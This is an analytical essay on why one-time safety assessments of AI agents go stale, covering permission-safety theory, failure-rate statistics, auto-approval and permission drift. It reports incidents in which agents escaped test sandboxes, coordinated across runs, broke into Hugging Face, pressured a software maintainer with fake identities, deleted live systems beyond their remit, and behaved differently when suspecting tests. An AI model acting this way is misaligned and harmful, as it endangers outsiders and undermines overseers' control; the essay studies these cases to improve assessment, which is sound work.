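Computer scientists asked a similar question about operating systems fifty years earlier. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over that object. Commands check the table for certain rights and, if they are present, add or delete rights or create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, a file's owner can use a command to let another program read the file.

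The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could add a particular right to a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues call such an addition a leak. They prove that the question is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system.

They do this by showing that the table can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Each subject represents one cell of the machine's memory, and its rights record the symbol stored there and, where relevant, the machine's current state. The commands carry out the machine's steps, and a chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every system of permissions.

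This proof depends on the ability to create new subjects without limit. If commands cannot create anything, an algorithm can always answer the question, though it may take impractically long. The question is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, but Harrison and colleagues consider such systems unrealistic. Even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations.

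Some richer models are much easier to analyse. The textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* describes the take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976. In this model, subjects can create new objects but can pass on rights only in a few specified ways, and an algorithm can decide whether a system is safe in time proportional to the system's size. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara give an algorithm for another established model, the Graham–Denning scheme. Its running time grows with the cube of the input size, so an input twice as large takes about eight times as long. They call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable whenever owners can pass on access at their discretion.

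Removing permissions can also affect whether a system counts as safe. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the 1976 proof that safety is decidable for one-operation commands wrongly ignored deletions. The original definition counts it as a leak when a program loses a right and then regains it. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof and showed that safety is still decidable for these commands. They also argue for a more intuitive definition, under which a system is unsafe only if a right can appear where it did not exist at the start.

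Harrison and colleagues recommend leaving trusted subjects out of the analysis. Otherwise, a system would count as unsafe whenever an owner could give away a right, even if nobody expected the owner to do so. Leaving them out makes sense when the concern is unauthorised access, but it would hide much of configuration drift, in which trusted people loosen controls for ordinary reasons. An assessor of agents needs to include the managers, vendors and institutions that can change the configuration.

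*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) describes a way to identify the smallest groups of parties that can together make an action happen, including groups in which no member could do so alone. In the workspace example, one such group might be the people who control customer records, outside email and the workspace.

### Agents whose rules are only partly known

Harrison and colleagues stress that their undecidability result does not rule out safety proofs for individual systems or restricted classes of systems, so it may still be possible to show that a particular agent is safe. A company could make its deployment easier to analyse by preventing agents from creating accounts or sub-agents. With the number of accounts fixed, the system could not grow without limit, though the analysis might still take a long time.

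Not knowing all the rules is probably a bigger obstacle in practice. A company can list its agents' tools and permissions, but it may not know every way a language model could combine them. If the calendar trick is missing from the list of rules, the calculation will wrongly classify the configuration as safe. A safe result therefore means only that the known rules do not lead to a forbidden capability.

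The model can also overstate danger. It assumes that an agent never loses a capability, although an agent might use up a one-time approval code. It also leaves out probability, so a disclosure it classes as reachable may still be very unlikely. Quantities are awkward to represent, since limits of $2 million and $500 million on a trading agent's exposure would have to appear as separate capabilities.

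Rules with several preconditions seem to be common. Spera examined 900 runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks and found such dependencies in 42.6% of them. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench, where an automated method inferred the dependencies, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which supplied them explicitly. These figures do not measure how often the combinations are dangerous, and Spera had not yet completed the planned checks on two other collections.

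Spera argues that better design of individual components cannot fix the problem, which is true if the rules stay the same. But a better component can sometimes remove a rule. In *ChainCaps*, data carries limits on where an agent may send it, and those limits still apply after the agent combines or summarises the data. In the workspace example, these limits could stop the marketing agent from emailing customer data while leaving all three permissions in place. Someone would still have to anticipate the danger to set the right limits.

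Some experimental evidence suggests that controls on combinations of permissions can help. *Unsafe Only in Combination* tests agents with and without untrusted content, private data and an external channel, to estimate the extra risk when all three are present. It also introduces a shield that represents dangerous combinations as weighted rules and changes unsafe tool calls. Across three sets of tasks, the shield reduced the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%. It could be considerably less effective against combinations its designers did not anticipate.

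## What a one-time assessment establishes and when it stops applying

A calculation of what an agent could reach depends on rules that somebody has already written down. Assessors therefore also run agents and watch what they do, which can reveal behaviour nobody had listed. The result is evidence about the setup they ran. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue that prompt formats, the settings used to run the model and the surrounding software are part of what an agent evaluation measures. They also observe that organisations use evaluation results to decide whether to grant more autonomy. An organisation may therefore respond to a good result by giving the agent more autonomy, which makes the result out of date.

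### The conditions behind a finding

Developers publish many of their findings in system cards, technical reports on how they built and tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of the model as an agent in the programming tool Claude Code and in settings where it operates a computer. Among the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. A firm that relied on these results would be assuming that at least nine conditions hold.

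| Condition | What the tests held fixed | A change that would make the finding inapplicable |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Opus 5.5 | The provider replaces the model |
| Prompts | The instructions and requests in the tests | The firm tells the agent to finish every task without asking questions |
| Tools | Claude Code and computer use | The firm connects a payment service |
| Permissions | What those tools could read and alter | The agent receives a password for the live customer database |
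| Human review | Whatever approvals the tests required | Staff stop checking code before it goes live |
| Safeguards | Anthropic's additional production safeguards were off | None for these tests if the safeguards stay off; a finding that relied on them would lapse |
| Task length | The time and steps each test allowed | A one-hour job becomes a week-long one |
| Number of copies | The runs tested, and any contact between them | The firm starts a thousand copies that share a workspace |
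| Environment | The files, websites and other parties in the tests | A marketplace admits other firms' agents |

A finding that no longer applies may still be true, but showing that requires new evidence. Stricter settings are usually less worrying than looser ones. For example, a customer who uses Opus 5.5 with the production safeguards on probably faces less risk of misuse than the agent tests suggest.

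Sometimes a condition that an assessment relies on is false from the start. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were missing from the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Any assessment that assumed the filters were running would never have applied to those chats, even though nothing had changed since the assessment.

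The model itself can also change between assessment and release. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) sets out conditions under which its analysis of Claude Opus 4 would extend to later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. A firm could write similar conditions for tools, human review and the number of copies.

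Who uses the model also matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about catastrophic harm from use inside and outside the company. An argument that relies on the company's internal monitoring would not automatically cover a customer without such monitoring.

### From 50 runs a day to 50,000

The number of copies is easy to overlook because each agent's settings can stay exactly the same. Suppose an assessor runs an agent 3,000 times and sees no failures, such as unauthorised payments. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

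(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1% per run

A clean record puts an upper bound on the true failure rate of about 3 divided by the number of runs. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance.

| Runs per day in use | Most failures to expect per day at the 0.1% bound | Clean test runs needed to bring that down to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05, or one every 20 days | 3,000 |
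| 5,000 | 5 | 300,000 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 3 million |

A small firm might reasonably accept the risk in the first row. With the same test result, a firm with 50,000 runs a day could not rule out 50 failures a day, although the true number could be zero. If each failure cost €900, like the wholesaler's forged invoice, the upper bound on daily losses would be €45 in the first row and €45,000 for the larger firm.

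The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble those in use and are independent of one another. If the 3,000 runs are 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the task alone determines whether the agent fails, the assessor has only 30 independent observations. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises to about 10%, so even 50 runs a day could produce about five failures.

Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so they can fail together. An average of 50 failures a day could mean 50 every day, or 50,000 on one day in a thousand, when a supplier introduces a confusing invoice format, and none on the other days. The firm might cope with the first pattern but go bankrupt from the second.

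The overall incident rate can be low even when one group of runs is dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Three of the cases were among about 141,000 transcripts where Anthropic believed internet access was possible, a rate of one in 47,000. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found all four cases and no others as severe, a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, largely because the wider search covered many other kinds of activity. All four cases came from evaluations built by the same partner.

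The upper limit on the failure rate also depends on how many failures the assessor notices. After 3,000 runs with no recorded failures, it is about 0.1% if the assessor would notice every failure and about 0.2% if the assessor would notice only half. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth case.

### Two tests in July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 began in cybersecurity tests, and in both the evaluators had made a mistaken assumption about access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked agents to find protected data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. It allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI expected the agents to use the internet to download tools.

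In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

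The separation between the agents and AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break through it. But AISI's assumption about how agents would use the access it had given them was wrong. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier generations of models. The access stayed the same, but stronger models made that approval out of date, and AISI acknowledges that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

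The agents' instructions, as well as their access, contributed to the misbehavior. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

A month before the incident, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 to rate the alignment risk "very low". The incident does not refute that rating if it refers to catastrophic harm, as Anthropic's later ratings do, but it does show that the rating was not a reliable sign that the agent would leave strangers alone.

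OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company meant to keep its agents isolated from the internet and, in most settings, from one another. It had tested and validated the sandbox, the restricted computing environment in which they ran. Agents still reached the internet, exchanged messages across separate tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained limited private data. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

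An assessor who relied on the intended settings would have wrongly recorded "no internet access". An internal OpenAI team had seen an agent with disallowed internet access in late May, but the company did not understand the wider implications when it dealt with a related security incident in early July. It made some repairs and resumed the tests.

The tests also lacked several protections that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure in such tests, and found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. A test of one setup may therefore reveal little about another. OpenAI was also not monitoring the models' written reasoning during the tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

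Task difficulty also seems to have mattered. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An agent that behaves well on tasks it can finish may behave differently when it gets stuck.

Both incidents undermine the assumption that runs are independent. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused its accounts and material. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and divided up work. Running more copies of an agent can therefore increase both the number of attempts and each attempt's chance of success.

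These incidents show that an evaluator can know the intended access settings and still misjudge what an agent will do with them, or whether the settings work at all. They happened in tests under unusually permissive conditions, and AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, so they do not establish how often such misjudgments happen in ordinary businesses.

### Agents that suspect a test

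An agent may also behave differently because it suspects that someone is testing it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Reviewers used tools that examine the model's internal workings and linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these percentages do not show whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

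A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse as a result. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's incident in simulation. Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models, but they think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test. But Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that the maintainer was simulated.

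A mistaken belief does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 signs that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test. Even with all 16, the agent continued the attack in every sample. But when they asked it directly, it usually recognised that the attack would harm a real person. A firm that questioned the agent about its limits before launch could therefore get correct answers to every question and still not expect the attack.

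### Testing for the worst case

An assessor can test a much more permissive setup than the one a firm plans to launch, with the safeguards off, wide access and considerable effort to draw out everything the agent can do. This is probably the best defence of static assessment, because if the agent cannot cause a particular harm even then, many later changes to supervision and access should not matter. The reasoning resembles the rule that a safe set of permissions stays safe when someone removes one.

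The accountant could have applied this approach to the wholesaler's invoice agent. The agent failed on two of the five forgeries (40%) when judged without the bookkeeper's checks. An approval based on that figure might have allowed it to draft payments but never to send them, no matter how reliable its ordinary work became.

Anthropic tested a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training on a simulated covert influence campaign. This version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Such a result can inform decisions about users who later get around the ordinary model's refusals.

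Worst-case testing, which gives an agent every available tool, works better for capability than for behaviour. An agent that cannot complete a harmful task with every tool should not be able to complete it with fewer, but it will not necessarily behave better with less access. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, so removing a legitimate tool could make an agent more likely to look for an illegitimate one, and a test with every tool available could miss this.

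The extra margin can also rule out useful agents. An agent that fails with every gate open may still be suitable for a restricted job, but a firm that insists on the stricter test won't be able to use it. Safety margins in filters involve a similar trade-off. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, while it worked to reduce how many harmless requests its filters flagged by mistake.

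Wide access can put outsiders at risk during a test. After the July incident, AISI decided that evaluators must justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it began building finer controls into its test networks. This should protect outsiders, but it means the tests cover fewer later configurations. A simulated internet could let tests cover some of the missing ones if agents found it convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognised the simulation too often.

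Even an ideal test can only include changes somebody has thought of. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations can apply for Mythos through verification programmes that Anthropic recently expanded. A test of Mythos can measure what the model does with fewer safeguards, but it cannot establish how many organisations will have access next year or which systems they will connect to it.

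Legal changes are harder still to test in advance. An assessor could have given Donnat's trading agent a simulated derivatives account and watched it sign contracts, but the losses from real contracts would depend on whether courts enforced them, whether a clearinghouse could cancel a mistaken trade and how many other firms held the same position. Assessors can simulate reforms that regulators are already discussing, but they are less likely to anticipate that a bank will shorten its delay on large transfers three years after the assessment because its human customers find the delay annoying.

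## How agents come to work with less supervision

People inside firms also loosen supervision when it annoys them. Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, used to ask for separate approval to run a failing test, edit the source file and rerun the test. Giri and Raina (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that after enough of these prompts, many users turned on a setting that approves everything. In one week, users granted 97.1% of Kiro's requests, and 13.4% of sessions started with approvals switched off.

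A firm can also raise an agent's autonomy by giving it longer tasks, moving it to a stronger model under the old permissions, letting it keep memories or start sub-agents, or reusing an old permission for a new purpose. Each step can look like routine maintenance, and a firm can find it hard to refuse when a competitor already supervises its agents less.

### Anthropic's usage study

The most detailed public evidence on how supervision changes is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which uses data from Claude Code and the public API. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see how long the agent worked and when users stepped in. The API, through which other companies build their own agents on Claude, covers many more kinds of use, but there Anthropic could examine only isolated tool calls (single actions such as running a command), of which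 it sampled 998,481.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

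Other results suggest that users continue to supervise the agent. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled or people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

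Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Users supplied missing context or a correction in only 32% of them, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Longer turns also give users more opportunities to interrupt.

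The 73% figure could be too high or too low. Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound on the involvement visible in the data. But a customer's staff might also review an agent's work later, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also could not separate real use from tests, and agents that make many tool calls count for more in the sample. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

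The rise in auto-approval may also partly reflect who kept using Claude Code rather than how they changed, since people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so users who preferred less supervision had to start with more than they wanted.

### When the default changes

That default no longer applies to many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for current versions in the terminal and in VS Code, a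 code editor. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*, reports that GitHub made a similar option generally available for its Copilot agent in October.

Claude Code users who had never chosen a mode received a notice, but the change took effect without any action from them. A firm that assessed the agent in July with a person approving each action could have had a different configuration by September because its supplier had changed a default.

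Anthropic's main argument for the change is that manual approval was not working well. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

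The testers worked in a practice environment, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own code was at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. Still, a survey of 203 users of coding agents suggests the same thing. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) reports that 61% of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

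### How much protection review provides

The number of harmful actions that get through depends on both how many actions reviewers see and how well they review them. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones they see. If the firm auto-approves 20% of actions, 20 harmful ones go unseen and reviewers miss eight of the other 80, so 28 get through. At 40% auto-approval, 40 go unseen and reviewers miss six of the other 60, so 46 get through.

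With H harmful actions, an auto-approved share a and a catch rate c, the calculation is:

missed harms = H × [1 − c × (1 − a)]

| Harmful actions that reviewers catch, of those they see | Missed at 20% auto-approval | Missed at 40% auto-approval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28 | 46 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 89 | 92 |

Raising auto-approval to 40% lets through 64% more harmful actions when the reviewers are good. It makes little difference with reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who were already missing most of the harm. Fewer prompts could even improve these reviewers' results if they paid more attention to the prompts that remained. If they caught just over 18% of the harmful actions they saw, fewer than the original 89 would get through. Closer attention could not offset the change at the firm with good reviewers, because the 40 harmful actions they never see already exceed the original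 28.

The example assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly, but a sensible user would auto-approve the safest actions first. If the additional 2,000 auto-approved actions contained only two harmful ones instead of 20, the total in the first row would rise from 28 to about 30. Also, the example's percentages are shares of actions, whereas Anthropic measured the share of sessions with full auto-approval. Nobody can therefore use Anthropic's figures to calculate how many harms real users miss.

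A classifier that checked all 10,000 actions and caught 89% of the harmful ones would miss only 11. That would be much better than either row of the table, but Anthropic measured the 89% on obviously dangerous commands, and subtler harms may be harder to catch. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples designed to fool it, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Even if the miss rate is low, firms that use the same classifier share its weaknesses, just as copies of one model share theirs.

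### Task difficulty, running time and autonomy

People often cite longer tasks as evidence that agents have become more autonomous. METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of task length, but it uses length to measure difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

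Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That figure is the time the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. It does not measure how long anyone lets an agent work unsupervised.

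Two hypothetical agents show how far the measures can diverge:

| Agent's work | Time a person would need | Time the agent runs | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a difficult software fault | 5 hours | 40 minutes | Every command |
| Sorting incoming email | 1 minute per message | A month | None |

The first agent does harder work, but the second has more autonomy in execution. METR would not count the month of sorting as a month-long task, because it treats many separate short tasks as one short task done many times. Running time can also fall as an agent does more work. If ten sub-agents split 100 minutes of work, the turn might last ten minutes, and a chart of turn length would show a decline.

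Anthropic's February study compares its longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable but still infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That inference needs some caution, because a model that succeeds on half of a set of self-contained tasks also fails on half, and the time horizon does not measure how much damage such failures would do in a firm's live systems.

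Several analyses also suggest treating the horizons as rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts extrapolations from METR's data, at an 80% success rate, at 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed in its own internal work and 41 times Google's. AI's ability to work unsupervised is clearly growing, but a firm cannot tell from these horizons how long to leave an agent alone.

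The autonomy granted to an agent needs its own measure. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the orchestration code, the software that runs an agent, without running the agent. This could reveal that a firm had removed an approval step, but not that the person responsible for the step had stopped reading the requests.

### New models and memories under old permissions

A permission stays in force when the model behind it changes. Claude Code users can write standing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. An interpreter rule is almost as broad, because a program can do nearly anything the user can.

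Suppose a developer writes such a rule for a model that can manage only short scripts. A year later, the same rule applies to a model that can write a program to reorganise the company's entire database. The rule now permits far more in practice, even though the developer has granted nothing new. AISI's decision to allow internet access in its tests became outdated in a similar way. Auto mode removes part of the problem by setting these broad rules aside, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

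An agent can also change between model updates if it learns from its own work. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey research on agents that update their own memories, tools, skills, workflows or model. They describe a loop in which the agent acts, receives feedback, generates possible updates, selects one and stores it. In simplified form:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, δₜ)

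Here Aₜ is the agent's state at step t, δₜ is the selected update, and U is the operation that stores that update. Each task therefore starts with a slightly different agent, and after a thousand steps the agent may be quite different from the one that was assessed.

None of the updates has to contain anything harmful. Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeper confirms by telephone that a supplier has changed banks, and the invoice agent stores the new account number. That update is useful and correct. Later the agent generalises it into a rule that it should accept new bank details whenever a supplier emails them. Nobody at the firm approved that rule, and a forger can exploit it. Chen and colleagues stress that an update is not authorised for wider use just because it was useful on one task. Deleting the original note would not necessarily remove the rule derived from it, and they found little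 research that tests whether repairs also fix what an agent has derived from the original update.

Sub-agents also make supervision harder because a person who supervised one agent may now have to follow several at once. If a main agent passes the invented bank rule to ten sub-agents, correcting the main agent's memory would still leave ten copies in use.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

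In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, assigned the AI agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which AWS had designed for an engineer whose decisions a colleague would check. That access let Kiro bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an AWS service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

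In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort 695 incidents from two public repositories into 12 overlapping failure modes. They also record whether a person took part in each step or the agent led the work. They classify Kiro's outage as overextended authority, in which permissions granted for one purpose gradually extend to other activities. This mode appears in 44 incidents, 28 of them at high autonomy.

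Another incident in the collection shows that a permission may allow far more than its stated purpose. A company had an access token for managing internet domains, but the token could also destroy live data. A Cursor coding agent working on a routine task used it to delete the company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Even a user watching closely would hardly have had time to interrupt.

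Wang and colleagues also found 56 incidents of accumulated behavioural drift, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from its role or its user's wishes over repeated interactions. In one, customers of an office vending business spent three weeks persuading a Claude agent to lower prices and give away stock, until the business went broke. Unlike configuration drift, this can happen without any change to the agent's permissions. Of the 56 incidents, 43 happened at low autonomy, so the problem can occur even when a person stays involved.

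The counts do not measure how common either failure is, because the repositories contain only publicly reported incidents. Incident reports also rarely record details such as approval requirements consistently. The taxonomy establishes that old permissions cause harm in new uses, but not how often a firm had been loosening supervision beforehand.

### When growing trust is justified

Safety researchers call it "normalisation of deviance" when people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because nothing terrible has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any such damage. As shuttles kept returning safely, engineers and managers came to regard the damage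 as a known and tolerable risk.

If an agent occasionally opens files it does not need, its user might investigate the first time. By the twentieth time, if no harm has been done, the user may regard this as one of the agent's habits. The user's standard for what counts as a problem has then fallen, even though the agent is no safer.

People can also stop supervising a system that has shown no sign of a problem. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months before a fatal crash. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the final trip, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The driver had come to rely on the system after months of good performance, but it still could not handle the truck that crossed the road.

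Growing trust in agents can be justified. Checking every action of a reliable agent wastes time, and people who know their subject may have good reasons to delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice, and that experts' sessions succeeded more often. Users still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. However, the study leaves out non-interactive use, where supervision is probably weakest. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. These patterns are consistent with people learning, with good reason, to trust agents more,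 but controlled experiments would be needed to separate the effect of trust from that of better models and easier supervision.

A good record justifies more trust in an agent only if the user would have noticed harmful commands. Anthropic's testers noticed only 13.6% of them. A user who notices the same share and sees no problem in 3,000 approvals cannot rule out that about 0.7% of the commands were harmful, seven times the figure for a user who notices every harmful command. Users would discover some missed harms later through their consequences, which would make the record more informative, but a leaked password might go unnoticed for months.

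The record also has to cover the work the agent will do next. The wholesaler's owner had good evidence that the agent drafted ordinary invoices correctly, but less evidence about forgeries, since few had arrived. All of this evidence came from a period when the bookkeeper checked every payment, so a forger had little to gain from keeping an invoice under €1,000. If the bookkeeper kept checking a random tenth of the small payments, the owner might learn whether the new limit had attracted forgeries. Without any checks, a year with no reported problems would be very weak evidence that forgeries weren't getting through.

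## How access gates open, close and become hard to reverse

A firm decides how closely to supervise its agent, but other institutions decide much of what the agent can reach. During 2025 and 2026, those institutions loosened some rules and tightened others at all six of Donnat's gates.

Banks changed the legal terms of agent access through their contracts with customers. Wells Fargo told customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that new terms, including a clause on outside agents, would apply from 24 November to anyone who kept using the service. Faisal reports in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) that the bank now treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed to deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from owning property. The bill is compatible with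 the bank's terms, since the agent acts in its user's name.

Robinhood opened its trading accounts to outside agents in May 2026. These agents can also make credit card purchases without the customer approving each one, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026).

Several companies restricted AI agents' access to their services. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse, an agent made by Meta, from its marketplace in September because it appeared to capture and store customers' passwords. Delta stopped letting customers book flights through agents, and the review site Yelp now admits only agent providers that pay, according to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026). Yelp's payment requirement would not keep out a dangerous agent whose developer can afford it.

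The physical gate opened in stages at San Francisco's airport. In September 2025, the airport gave the driverless-car company Waymo a permit that began with tests in which a specialist sat behind the wheel. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service as it requests it. A seller of computing power that adopts x402 can serve an agent that has no account or credit card. In the labour market, the website RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, lets agents hire people for errands. Donnat's labour gate mainly concerns agents that compete for work, but an agent that can hire people can also get around a closed physical gate.

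### US banks in October 2026

Customers gave AI agents access to their bank accounts before the banks had decided whether to allow it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources, found that outside agents were operating inside customers' accounts at major US banks. The agents had generally logged in with passwords that customers gave them, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some banks also tracked agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

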